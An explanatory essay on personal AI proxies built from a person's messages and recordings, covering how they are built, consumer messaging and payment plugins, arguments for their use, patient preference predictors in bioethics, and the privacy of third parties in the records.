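# Personal AI proxies: consent, privacy and misrepresentation when an AI agent is built from a person's own records

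## What a personal AI proxy is and how one is built

A personal AI proxy is an AI system built from one person's emails, messages, posts, videos and recordings so that it can answer, write or act in that person's place. Vendors and researchers also call such systems clones, digital twins, doubles or personas. Most of the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The builder adapts this general model to the person either by including their records in the model's input each time it answers or by training the model further on them.

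Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, a company that issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, has a personal AI proxy. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and at first used it to write drafts. He then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees, since he cannot meet them all.

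### Imitating a person and serving one

Many AI products adapt to their users without being proxies. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls these products "personalized" agents and reserves "personal" for agents that replicate the user. A personalised assistant might learn over a few trips to stop offering a user early flights. A proxy might write to her brother about Christmas, and should give the answer she would have given, in the words she would have chosen. The proxy succeeds only if its answer matches hers, whereas the assistant need only satisfy her. When the proxy fails, someone else usually receives the wrong answer.

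Whether a program is an assistant or a proxy depends on how it is used as much as on how it is designed. A mail program that drafts replies in its user's style is an assistant while she reads and corrects every draft, but it becomes her proxy once the drafts go out unread.

### The Illinois system

In November 2026, Wellyanto's group at the University of Illinois published the design of a proxy for their paper's lead author, in enough detail to follow the process from the first export to the finished reply. They built the proxy to play a game modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game. Friends of the lead author each chatted by text for up to ten minutes with two unnamed players, him and the proxy, and then had to pick which one was him, and some picked the proxy.

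The lead author is the proxy's owner, the living person whom it represents. The friends who exchanged messages with it are its counterparts, as is anyone else who deals with a proxy, such as the recipient of an email that it wrote. Third parties are the other people in the owner's records, in this case 2,949 correspondents, including old classmates, relatives and dates, who may never deal with the proxy. A friend can be both a counterpart and a third party. Lawyers often use "third party" for the person on the other side of a deal, who is called a counterpart here.

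### Exporting and cleaning the archive

The owner first has to get the records out of the services that hold them. The Illinois archive came from Facebook Messenger, Apple iMessage, Instagram, WhatsApp, and the dating apps Tinder and Hinge. An open-source program copied the iMessages from a database on the owner's Mac, and WhatsApp has an export function. The other four let users download their data, as privacy laws such as the EU's data protection regulation require. The six services yielded 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations from 2013 to 2024. Almost two thirds of the messages came from Messenger.

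The owner had written only 38.9% of the messages. The rest are still useful, because a reply makes little sense without the message that prompted it, and a model that sees only one side of a conversation learns poorly how its owner responds to people. The dating apps export only the user's own messages, so the other side of those conversations was missing.

Wellyanto and colleagues then cleaned the records, a process they describe as laborious. They put timestamps and names into one format and removed links, pictures and automatic notices. The lead author removed sensitive conversations by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with close friends, some of whom had since died. The group replaced every correspondent's name with a code and deleted the key. This gives the correspondents some protection, but the group acknowledges that removing the names limits how much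 useful information the system can recall.

Builders who plan to train a model on the archive clean it differently, because the model learns from every message they keep. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, worked with ten years of a volunteer's private messages. They merged consecutive messages from one speaker if less than two minutes separated them, paired messages with replies inside a five-minute window, and removed repetitive, low-information replies such as bare acknowledgements. This left 72,652 messages. The filter improves the training data, but it makes a person who answers half of all messages with "ok" seem more talkative than they are.

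The choice of records also determines which side of the owner the proxy shows. An early Illinois prototype that drew only on WhatsApp, where the owner writes to his family, was polite and reserved. Another that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirty. The final version combined all six platforms, so it used the same blended manner with everybody. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that later systems should adjust to the relationship instead. Older records help up to a point. When Guo and colleagues gave their best system one more year of history at a time, the overlap between its wording and the volunteer's improved until about the eighth year, then levelled off and dipped slightly. This result comes from one person and a crude measure, but it fits the common observation that people's writing changes over a decade.

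### Long prompts and persona files

The simplest way to use the archive is to paste some of it into the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. Wellyanto and colleagues recount that earlier builders supplied two hours of interview transcripts this way, or the raw answers to a 500-question survey. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) used a single hand-picked chat of 15 to 38 messages as a sample of style. Because the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change, the text has to be sent with every request. The model's limit on prompt length restricts how much of the archive the builder can include.

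A persona file gets around the limit by summarising the archive. Someone, usually with the help of a language model, condenses the archive into a short written account of how the person thinks and writes, in a format that other agents can load. The makers of these files call them persona skills and call the process distillation. In AI, distillation also means training a small model on the output of a large one. *CounterPersona* (2026), a paper on defending people against unauthorised persona files, points out that persona distillation produces explicit documents and doesn't change model parameters. It also names several open-source projects that distil personas, including Immortal-Skill, Anyone-to-Skill and Nuwa-Skill.

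The best documented tool is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its original purpose was to preserve the judgment of a departing teammate. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The user supplies a name or alias and source material, which can include Slack or WeChat exports, email archives, PDFs and screenshots. From this material, the tool extracts how the person works (procedures, standards, rules of thumb) and how they deal with others (tone, habits of expression, boundaries). It writes the results into two editable text files, work.md and persona.md, and combines them in a third file that an agent loads when the user calls for it. An agent can also load either half alone. The files are in a folder on the user's machine, and the user can install it in several agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

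Users can correct the proxy in plain language. If a user objects that "he would not say that", the tool records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, saves the old version and regenerates the files. Because the files are readable, mistakes are easier to see and fix than with any other method, but anyone who obtains the files also gets a concise description of the person.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the result faithfully models anyone, and they ask readers to treat it as an editable technical object. That description is fair for the half that holds an engineer's checklist for reviewing code, but harder to defend for a file of someone's turns of phrase. The tool has settings for colleagues, celebrities and private relationships, and in all three, someone other than the person depicted can make the file.

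### Retrieval

Retrieval keeps the whole cleaned archive and finds the relevant parts at the moment of answering. Software cuts the archive into pieces and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a message arrives, the software converts the current conversation in the same way and looks for the nearest pieces. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

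cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q is the vector for the conversation and p the vector for a piece of the archive. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. Guo and colleagues, for instance, took the five nearest pieces, ignored any that scored below 0.35 and dropped near-duplicates.

The Illinois group used far more. They cut the archive into pieces of 500 tokens, stored these on Google's cloud service, and retrieved the 50 nearest pieces for every reply. That comes to 25,000 tokens, about four fifths of a prompt of roughly 31,000. The remainder was fixed or nearly so:

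- about 3,300 tokens of autobiography, which the owner wrote in an hour
- about 1,500 of instructions
- about 600 on his writing style
- about 400 of results from a 120-question personality test
- about 130 on the state of the game

The model was instructed not to sound like a helpful assistant, use bullet points, or invent biographical facts beyond those in the autobiography and the messages. The personality scores were included with verbal labels, such as "a bit cheerful" for a middling-to-high score on one scale. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, since retired, then wrote the reply for about four cents. The system waited before answering and displayed the text at typing speed, so a reply took around 25 seconds to arrive.

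The short documents supplied information that the archive lacked. The autobiography gave basic facts about the owner, which people rarely state to friends who already know them. The model treated the owner's "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, as a typing error until the style profile explained it. The personality test seemed to help least, mostly by offsetting the model's built-in politeness.

These are the builders' impressions. They chose 500 tokens and 50 pieces without trying alternatives, and they never tested the system with one component removed. They concede that the prompt alone, without the archive, might account for much of the performance. The Illinois work shows that a motivated person with an ordinary message history can build a working proxy without fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which components mattered.

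### Fine-tuning and hybrids

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the owner's writing, so that its parameters reflect the owner's habits. Each training example pairs a conversation up to some point with a target, the reply the owner sent. Over many examples, the model becomes more likely to produce similar replies.

Builders seldom adjust the whole model. Guo and colleagues found that doing so made their system substantially worse, and Shi and colleagues chose a lighter method in order to preserve the model's general ability to hold a conversation. Both used LoRA, which leaves each large table of parameters W as it was and adds a small correction to it:

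W′ = W + BA.

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W is 4,000 by 4,000 and the shorter dimension of both B and A is 4 (the setting Guo and colleagues used), training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million, which makes the method cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than five dollars on computing to fine-tune a small open model on a person's message history.

A fine-tuned model has no record to consult, and it can produce a fluent answer about a holiday that never took place. Most builders therefore combine methods. Shi and colleagues found that plain retrieval kept returning disjointed or outdated memories, so they used a language model to summarise conversations into individual memories, group those into larger episodes, and group the episodes into general themes, such as several years of quiz competitions. For each answer, a second model selects the relevant themes and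 passes on at most seven memories from them.

Guo and colleagues compared the approaches on the same volunteer. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter. Retrieval and memory helped more with questions about opinions and preferences, and the hybrids did best overall. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, natural answer about mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval mentioned fantasy and *The Lord of the Rings* in stiffer language, and the hybrid briefly named *Interstellar*. The answers also implied different tastes, which a friend of the volunteer might notice but a stranger could not. Both studies used small models that are now well behind the best, so fine-tuning may not give current models an advantage of the same size.

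The methods leave the owner's records in quite different places:

| Method | What it keeps | Where it sits | How the owner changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | Sample messages, interviews or a self-description, as plain text | In the owner's files; sent to the model with every request | Edit the text |
| Persona file | A short written summary of habits and judgment | In a folder that any compatible agent can load | Edit it or add a correction; copies elsewhere stay as they were |
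| Retrieval | The cleaned archive, in searchable pieces | In a database, often on a cloud company's servers | Delete or add pieces |
| Fine-tuning | Changed parameters, which nobody can read as text | In a file that runs with the model | Train again |

### Adding a voice and a face

All of these methods produce text. To give a proxy its owner's voice, builders pass the text to a speech model together with a recording of the owner. The model computes a numerical summary of the voice from the recording and uses it to generate new speech that sounds like the owner. With longer recordings, builders can also fine-tune the speech model. To add a face, they use a video model to animate a photograph or footage of the owner so that the lips and expression follow the speech. Adding a voice or face does not make the proxy's replies more accurate, and a wrong reply is probably more convincing in the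 owner's voice than in writing.

Recordings also supply text for building a proxy. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists audio and video transcripts among the traces used to create persona files, and the celebrity setting of COLLEAGUE.SKILL downloads subtitles and transcribes interviews.

### From answering to acting

Some proxies only answer questions, and a person decides what to do with the answers. Others act themselves, for example by sending a message from the owner's account, accepting an invitation or paying for a room. Both kinds can use the same model, but the builder of a proxy that acts also connects it to accounts and gives it permission to use them.

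Such connections are now an ordinary consumer feature. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reports that the plugin needs full disk access and that sending requires the user's approval by default. A user can make that approval persistent, which OpenAI advises against. Hall (2026), in *ChatGPT update adds Apple Messages integration on Mac*, adds that OpenAI's guide to the plugin lists a known issue with tasks that disable approval prompts. In October OpenAI released a similar plugin for iCloud Mail, which can send email. In November, according to its *Notes de version* (2026), it added a wallet that lets the agent make purchases once the user has reviewed the order and confirmed it with a fingerprint or face scan.

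The owner controls all this through a setting. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists levels from "Always ask", through permission to read and permission for low-risk actions, up to "Allow all actions". Only some apps and accounts offer that last level, which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk. The setting governs only how often ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has. Tasks can also start without the owner, for example when a new Gmail message arrives, but they pause if an action needs approval. OpenAI may also train its models on information from connected apps if a user on a personal plan has left the relevant option on.

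None of these features is a proxy by itself, since they help the user without imitating anyone. But the Apple Messages plugin works in Codex, which is one of the programs that accept persona files from COLLEAGUE.SKILL. An owner who installs both has an agent that writes like him and can message his contacts from his own account. If he has also made his approval persistent, nobody reads the messages before the agent sends them.

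### Where opinions divide

People who agree on how to build a proxy still disagree about whether anyone should use one. Some think people should be free to make stand-ins of themselves, much as they are free to hire a secretary or publish a memoir. Others note that other people wrote most of the archive at Illinois, and hold that the records belong to those people too. Still others hold that a model of a person cannot speak for that person, however accurate it is and whoever has agreed to it.

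The disagreement is about five questions: how closely a proxy matches its owner, whether it keeps private information confidential, whose permission it needs, whether those it deals with know it is a proxy, and who is bound by what it does. Better engineering might settle the first two, but the other three would remain even if the imitation were perfect.

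## The case for letting people build a stand-in of themselves

People who defend personal proxies usually argue first from ownership. People may publish their letters, sell the use of their photographs or tell an assistant how to answer their mail, and on this view a proxy is one more use of what already belongs to them. Dara Ladjevardian, who makes this argument, has a company, Delphi, that sells chatbots built from a customer's content to imitate the customer in text and voice. In The Straits Times, he calls such a chatbot an artefact of the person's mind, like a book or a painting.

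The argument depends on consent. The same software produces a deepfake when it is used on someone who has not agreed, and Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* uses consent to distinguish doubles from deepfakes. Creators who have made authorised doubles also value control over the result. Don Allen Stevenson III, an influencer who demonstrated Meta's tool for cloning creators at a company event, wrote that he controls what his double communicates and how.

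In 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a Snapchat influencer, announced that she had uploaded more than 2,000 hours of her content, voice and personality to create CarynAI, which she hoped would give her followers emotional support. Fans steered it into sexually explicit conversations, and she shut it down. She was free to create the double and withdraw it, but she could not control what it said in her voice while it was running. Delphi offers a "strictness" setting that limits a double to subjects its owner has trained it on. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts that any such setting can fully control a generative model.

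The ownership claim is a moral one, so no test of a proxy's performance could refute it. But it covers only what the owner has the right to give. It clearly covers a podcaster who builds a proxy from her own broadcasts. Jeremy Allaire's proxy at Circle, however, also drew on internal communications, which in most companies include much that other people wrote.

### Access to people who are short of time

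Most of the proxies that journalists have described exist because their owners don't have time to talk to everyone who wants to talk to them. Allaire built his with Anthropic's Claude and named it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". Any Circle employee can discuss an idea with it before taking the idea to him. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) lists LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Zoom chief executive Eric Yuan and investor Keith Rabois among those with replicas. Executives have used theirs on investor calls and to talk to new staff about company culture.

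Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers, sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, his AI stand-in. It holds about 100 conversations a day. A reporter whose article appeared in The Straits Times called it with a plan to sell peanut brittle to children. It told her, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, that her real customers were the parents.

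Other professionals use a proxy to reach people who can't afford their services. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, refers prospective clients who can't afford her fee to her podcast and book, and now also to her AI double. In January 2026, Greg Buzek, whose firm sells retail and hospitality research to large companies, launched a chatbot version of himself that discusses some of that research for US$30 a month. The neurosurgeon James Doty lent his voice and likeness to a "mental health companion" because, he said, many people can't get support when they need it. Students in an online Harvard Business School boot camp can bring AI versions of their professors into a group chat or practise a sales pitch on video avatars of them.

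Avatars can also help a person communicate across distance or language. At Wasabi, a cloud storage company, a marketing executive used hers to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese, and the chief marketing officer sent his to a board meeting he had to miss. If the owner has written or approved the script, a talking avatar is easier to defend than a chatbot, because it says only what the owner chose to say.

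Not everyone wants to deal with a stand-in. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) quotes Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School who teaches more than 500 students a year and offered his double for student meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he said. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his material and was delighted with it, but it did not catch on with the people he hoped would consult it. Ladjevardian replies that it is a mistake to think of the bots as replacements for meeting someone.

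His reply works for Cohn's clients, who would otherwise have read a book, but less well for Shipley's students, who would otherwise have asked Shipley. A proxy improves access if it serves people the owner would have turned away, and reduces it if the owner uses the proxy to turn more people away. Rachitsky tells people, with some embarrassment, to ask Lennybot.

This evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from owners, and Rachitsky has since become an adviser to Delphi. These reports show that people use proxies, but they don't measure whether callers received the advice the owner would have given.

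### Facing institutions that already use AI

A proxy may be a convenience for a chief executive, but for someone whose bank has refused her a loan, the case for having one rests on an imbalance of power. Companies and governments already run what Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, calls Institutional AIs, which can affect who gets a job, a loan, medical care or a prison sentence. The people affected often have no interface to the system and no standard way to question it, and even experts often cannot understand how it works. Whitt considers laws that restrain such systems, like the EU's AI Act, useful but incomplete, and argues that ordinary people should also have trusted agents of their own that can query and contest an institution's decision.

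Whitt distinguishes two things that such an agent needs, "agenticity" and "agentiality". Agenticity is the ability to act in complicated settings. It requires a connection to the institution's system, so Whitt proposes technical standards that would let a small personal agent deal with a large corporate one. Agentiality is a relationship in which the agent authentically represents its user. For this, Whitt proposes that personal agents operate under duties of care and loyalty, drawn from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first. Without these duties, an agent may be a "double agent", a phrase Whitt takes from the security writer Bruce Schneier for an agent that appears to work for the user but covertly serves the company behind it.

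Consumer products have since become much more capable. ChatGPT, for example, now has a messaging plugin and a wallet. But greater capability does not create a duty of loyalty to the user, and a company that trains its models on data from a user's connected accounts has interests of its own.

Whitt's argument supports an agent that acts for its user more clearly than it supports one that imitates her. An agent disputing the refused loan has to know her finances and the terms she would accept, but not her sense of humor. Still, an agent that bargains without consulting her at every step needs a good model of what she wants, and her records are an obvious source for one.

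The moral claim that people should not have to face automated institutions unaided leaves open the factual question of whether a proxy would help them. A proxy that holds ten years of someone's messages could also harm her if the institution's system can get it to reveal them.

### Holding the model oneself

Whitt asks whether the institutions or the people represented should own these agents. One defence of self-made proxies follows from that question, and it holds even if the proxies aren't good in themselves. If models of people are going to exist anyway, the person modelled should hold the model. It is plausible that such models will exist anyway. Sensay, a start-up, plans to help companies keep an AI version of departing employees as a sort of consultant. BuddyPro, which makes doubles of experts, uses the same argument in its marketing, telling experts that if AI is going to replace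 expert advice, they should "make sure it's YOUR AI doing the replacing."

In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) implements the idea in software and argues for "user-held representation". The software condenses a person's writing into a "behavioral specification", a document of about 7,000 tokens (5,000 words) that records recurring patterns of judgment such as "spiritual integrity over social cost". It resembles a persona file but focuses on how the person reasons and omits tone of voice.

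Gulaya tested the approach on 14 historical figures whose autobiographies are out of copyright. The software wrote a specification of each person from half of their book, and a language model used it to predict how they would respond to situations in the other half. Five other models graded the predictions against what the person had written. The specification gave most of the benefit of supplying the full source text, at about a twenty-fifth of the length. It helped most with people the model had learned little about in training, a group that includes nearly everyone alive.

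For a person who wants to keep control, the document's small size matters as much as the score. Like a persona file, it is short enough for her to check and correct, and she can move it from one company's agent to another's without handing over the archive each time. The test does not show that she would recognise herself in the result, because all 14 subjects were dead and could not be asked.

Having a model of themselves doesn't let people prevent a colleague from making another with a tool like COLLEAGUE.SKILL, and a model that is a short document is easy to copy. Someone persuaded by this argument therefore also has reason to want a rule against unauthorised models.

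### The patient who can no longer speak

The most serious proposal for a proxy comes from medical ethics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Her medical team revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

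The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, under which relatives should choose what the patient would choose. They often get it wrong. Earp and colleagues put their accuracy only slightly above chance when no treatment is clearly indicated. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a somewhat more favorable review, in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing and doubt their decision afterwards.

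In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using survey data to estimate what a particular patient would want. Researchers would ask many people about hypothetical illnesses and find out how their answers varied with age, sex and other characteristics. Critics objected that a decision based on what similar people tend to choose does not respect the patient as an individual. The personalised predictor, which Rid and Wendler also helped propose, answers that objection by using the patient's own records.

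Earp and colleagues would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, blog posts, social media activity and past treatment decisions, among other records. They would repeat medically relevant records more often in training than, say, her purchase history, to give them more weight. A patient who planned ahead could also answer questionnaires about future illness, or play a forced-choice game designed to bring out values that people find hard to state. Relatives could add what they remember. The model would then estimate which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family to decide, and how certain she would be about each. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue. The doctors and family would consider that estimate but still make the decision.

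Ideally S would have agreed to the predictor while she was well and chosen which records to include. Earp and colleagues argue that a right to privacy includes a right to share one's own data. For patients who never agreed, they list several options: asking the relatives, using only public material, building the predictor anyway, or not building one. They don't choose among these, which leaves a large gap, because a person who never wrote an advance directive (a document stating her wishes about future treatment) probably never authorised a predictor either.

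The proposal is strong because nobody can ask S directly. Circle's staff can wait for Allaire, but in S's case someone has to decide, and without a proxy her family must guess. Her situation also means she can never correct the proxy's mistakes.

### The predictor's critics

The proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* and more elsewhere. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer them one by one in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Some critics doubted that the proposal would work. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, whatever the patient thought. Earp and colleagues point out that Starke, Jox and others later built a working predictor.

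The prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports about the same accuracy for GPT-4, given a small sample of a patient's earlier choices. Both results are encouraging for prediction in general, but they are only slightly better than the two-thirds accuracy of relatives in Funer and Hempeler's review. Neither system used people's emails, so neither result shows that an ordinary archive reveals what its owner would want in intensive care.

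*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against personalised patient preference predictors (P4s), models that use a patient's own records to predict which treatment she would choose. It argues that those records either state her wishes plainly or don't state them at all. In its example, Alice is paralysed and brain-damaged after a car crash. If she messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a life, her family should read that message, with its date and setting, instead of a model's paraphrase. If she never discussed anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on what other people tend to say, and her family may mistake it for hers.

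The hardest case is a patient whose views had begun to change. Suppose Alice had defended her church's teaching against withdrawing life support for years, but had recently confided her doubts to one friend. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the opinion she had expressed more often. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements, for and against, and shows them word for word with their sources. Its results would be easier to check, but they would also expose more private information. Marchegiani concedes that a family looking for views on life support might come across evidence of an affair, or something the other person in a conversation had said in confidence.

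This objection is convincing against a model trained on whatever a person happened to write. It is weaker when the patient has deliberately answered questions about treatment, because the model then has relevant evidence and only has to extend it to situations the questions didn't cover. Some of the proposal's backers have moved in this direction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from structured scenarios and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with its participants 86.7% of the time. Such a system is probably better than a digital twin made from old emails.

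Other critics would object even to a perfect predictor. Funer and Hempeler hold that a patient makes a decision when she writes an advance directive, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would have preferred. The bioethicist Marco Annoni similarly argues that autonomy means taking part in the decision as well as getting the right result. Earp and colleagues accept that a deliberate choice ranks above a prediction, but reply that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write directives, and that a recent review found no evidence that planning ahead changes treatment at the end of life. The best answer came from two of the commentators, Ballantyne and Style, who suggested that the predictor draft a directive while the patient is still well, which she could then correct and approve as her own decision.

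Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, also worry that if the predictor is accurate, doctors and relatives may feel morally or even legally bound to follow it, and lose the freedom to do what they think best for the patient. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional for families unless the patient had asked for it, and would leave people responsible for the decision. Even so, a husband who disagreed with a predictor meant to represent his wife would face strong pressure to justify his decision.

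Earp and colleagues also concede that the predictor should not always imitate the patient. Another critic, Schwan, asked whether it should aim at the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, and they chose her values. They argue that if a patient refused a drip while competent because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs once she is unconscious. A proxy that copied her choices would refuse the drip, so the predictor they want would sometimes have to go against the person it was built to represent.

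## The case from the other people in the records

A predictor trained on S's emails would also learn from what her friends, relatives and employer had written to her. The same is true of almost every proxy that draws on private correspondence, and some critics conclude that a personal archive never belongs to one person. Wellyanto and colleagues, who built such a proxy, call communication data "inherently relational". On this view, the owner can consent to a proxy for himself but not for the people he corresponded with.

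Their archive of 434,085 messages covers the owner's exchanges with 2,949 correspondents. He wrote 38.9% of the messages, so other people wrote about 265,000. His own messages also contain information about the correspondents. A reply that consoles a friend over a divorce discloses the divorce, so deleting everyone else's messages would not remove all the information about them.

Most of these people hardly knew him. Half of the 4,637 conversations contained five messages or fewer, and nearly half began and ended within a day, but one ran to 10,004 messages. The archive therefore holds a few remarks from each of many acquaintances and years of confidences from a much smaller group.

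The Illinois group took a good deal of care to protect the owner's correspondents. The owner was the only researcher who saw their messages. He kept the raw files on his own device and sent only versions without names to his Google account, under paid terms that bar Google from using customers' text to improve its products. A researcher watched every game and could stop it if the proxy revealed something about someone else, which never happened. Afterwards the group destroyed the messages. But the owner and his colleagues chose all these protections, and they acknowledge that the correspondents had not explicitly consented. Someone who wants to keep a proxy for years also could not destroy the messages, because the proxy needs them.

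### Contextual integrity

Wellyanto and colleagues analyse the problem using contextual integrity, a principle the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist, but not with her employer. In later work, Nissenbaum identifies five features of an information flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or legal duty. A change in any one of them can breach the norms of the setting, even if the information is the same and nobody stole it.

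Suppose Ruth texts her friend Tom, over two years, about her drinking, her treatment and her search for a new job. Under the norms of friendship, Tom may raise these things with her and might ask his wife for advice, but he may not tell Ruth's boss.

If Tom rereads the thread before her birthday, all five features stay the same, and he learns nothing she did not choose to tell him.

If Tom asks an AI what Ruth has said about her health, he is still the one who reads the answer, but a company's software has handled her messages under that company's terms for storage, training and legal requests. The answer may also contain new information, because a summary might connect things Ruth mentioned but never connected herself, such as a clinic one spring and a missed interview the next. Whether this breaches her privacy is debatable. Email providers have scanned messages for spam for decades, and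 few correspondents mind. A search that ran entirely on Tom's computer and kept no copy would differ little from using the search box in his messaging program, but one that leaves Ruth's medical history with a company is harder to defend.

If Tom's proxy answers strangers using the thread, it could pass on what Ruth wrote to anyone. A recruiter might ask whether Tom knows any good candidates, and the proxy might suggest Ruth because she has been looking for a job. That would plainly breach the terms on which she told him. Even a proxy that never repeats a secret still uses her messages, because a system like the one at Illinois puts 50 old passages into the prompt for every reply, whoever is asking. Researchers have begun to measure how often such material leaks.

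The principle depends on existing expectations, which are changing. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of those expectations, but a new practice can overcome that presumption if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Tom could argue that AI search helps him remember what Ruth is going through and so makes him a better friend. He has to make that argument, because Ruth's having sent him the messages isn't enough to justify searching them with AI. A podcaster has much less to justify, since her guests knew they were speaking to strangers.

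### OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin

The argument over AI search of private threads became prominent on 20 August 2026, when OpenAI released its Apple Messages plugin for the Mac. The plugin covers iMessage, SMS and RCS, the newer replacement for SMS. The prompts OpenAI suggested, which MacRumors lists, are mundane: offer a friend some free evenings for dinner, put birthdays in the calendar, find spam to delete. But the plugin can also summarise whom a person talks to and what about, which is much more revealing than writing a text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*.

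Installing the ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages takes several deliberate steps. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*, the user has to let ChatGPT read the Mac's message history, give it Full Disk Access in the system settings, and grant it access to contact names and automation tools. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, points out that Full Disk Access also covers Mail, Safari's browsing history and local backups, and that no technical safeguard on the Mac limits OpenAI to Messages. The plugin is available on every plan, but only on Macs with Apple's own chips, and only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks.

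By default, the user approves each message before it is sent. Persistent approval covers only one conversation and lasts until the user removes it, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). The Next Web describes a known fault in which certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, which would mean that a safeguard fails. iClarified, in more detail, reports that Messages may be unable to display the confirmation it needs before sending if the user has given a task full access. If that is right, the message would more likely not be sent.

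OpenAI's response to the privacy worries is mostly about storage. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that, according to OpenAI, the plugin runs locally by default, doesn't index the message history, and reads messages only when a request calls for them. The desktop program keeps its conversations on the user's computer unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud. If they do, any messages in a conversation are stored there too, and may also inform the memories that ChatGPT keeps in the cloud.

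These limits mean that installing the plugin does not upload anyone's archive. But a company can process text without storing it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* notes that OpenAI processes every conversation a user has with ChatGPT, so a passage that the model summarises presumably has to leave the Mac. The Next Web complains that the release notes don't specify which parts leave. Proton adds that the training option on OpenAI's personal plans is on by default and covers conversations that draw on Messages. It is not clear how that option fits with keeping the text off OpenAI's servers.

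The person who installs the plugin controls all these settings. Paul Walsh, a security specialist whom Sataua interviewed, said that if he enabled it, the people he messages would never know and nobody would notify them. They also have no way to refuse. Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thinks the word is "a little too strong", because spyware works without the user's permission and this plugin is off until the user turns it on. That is a fair defence of how OpenAI treats its customer, but it doesn't cover Ruth, who gave no permission.

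Group chats make the problem worse, since one member who connects the plugin exposes everyone's messages. If one person in ten used such a tool and users were spread at random, about 65% of ten-person groups would include at least one user (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Anthropic offered this before OpenAI did. Its *Read and Send iMessages* (2026), an entry in its add-on directory, dates from March, and it also offers an iMessage plugin for Claude Code that reads the Mac's message database directly. The plugin lets the owner list which contacts may reach the assistant, but gives those contacts no similar control over what the assistant reads.

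### Why encryption does not help

iMessage uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's devices can unscramble it, and neither Apple nor the network can read it on the way. When it arrives, Tom's Mac has to turn it back into readable text, or he could not read it either, and the Mac keeps that text in a database on its disk. The plugin reads the database. As Wire's *Understanding the Privacy and Security Implications of OpenAI's Apple Messages Plugin* explains, the encryption has by then done everything it was designed to do.

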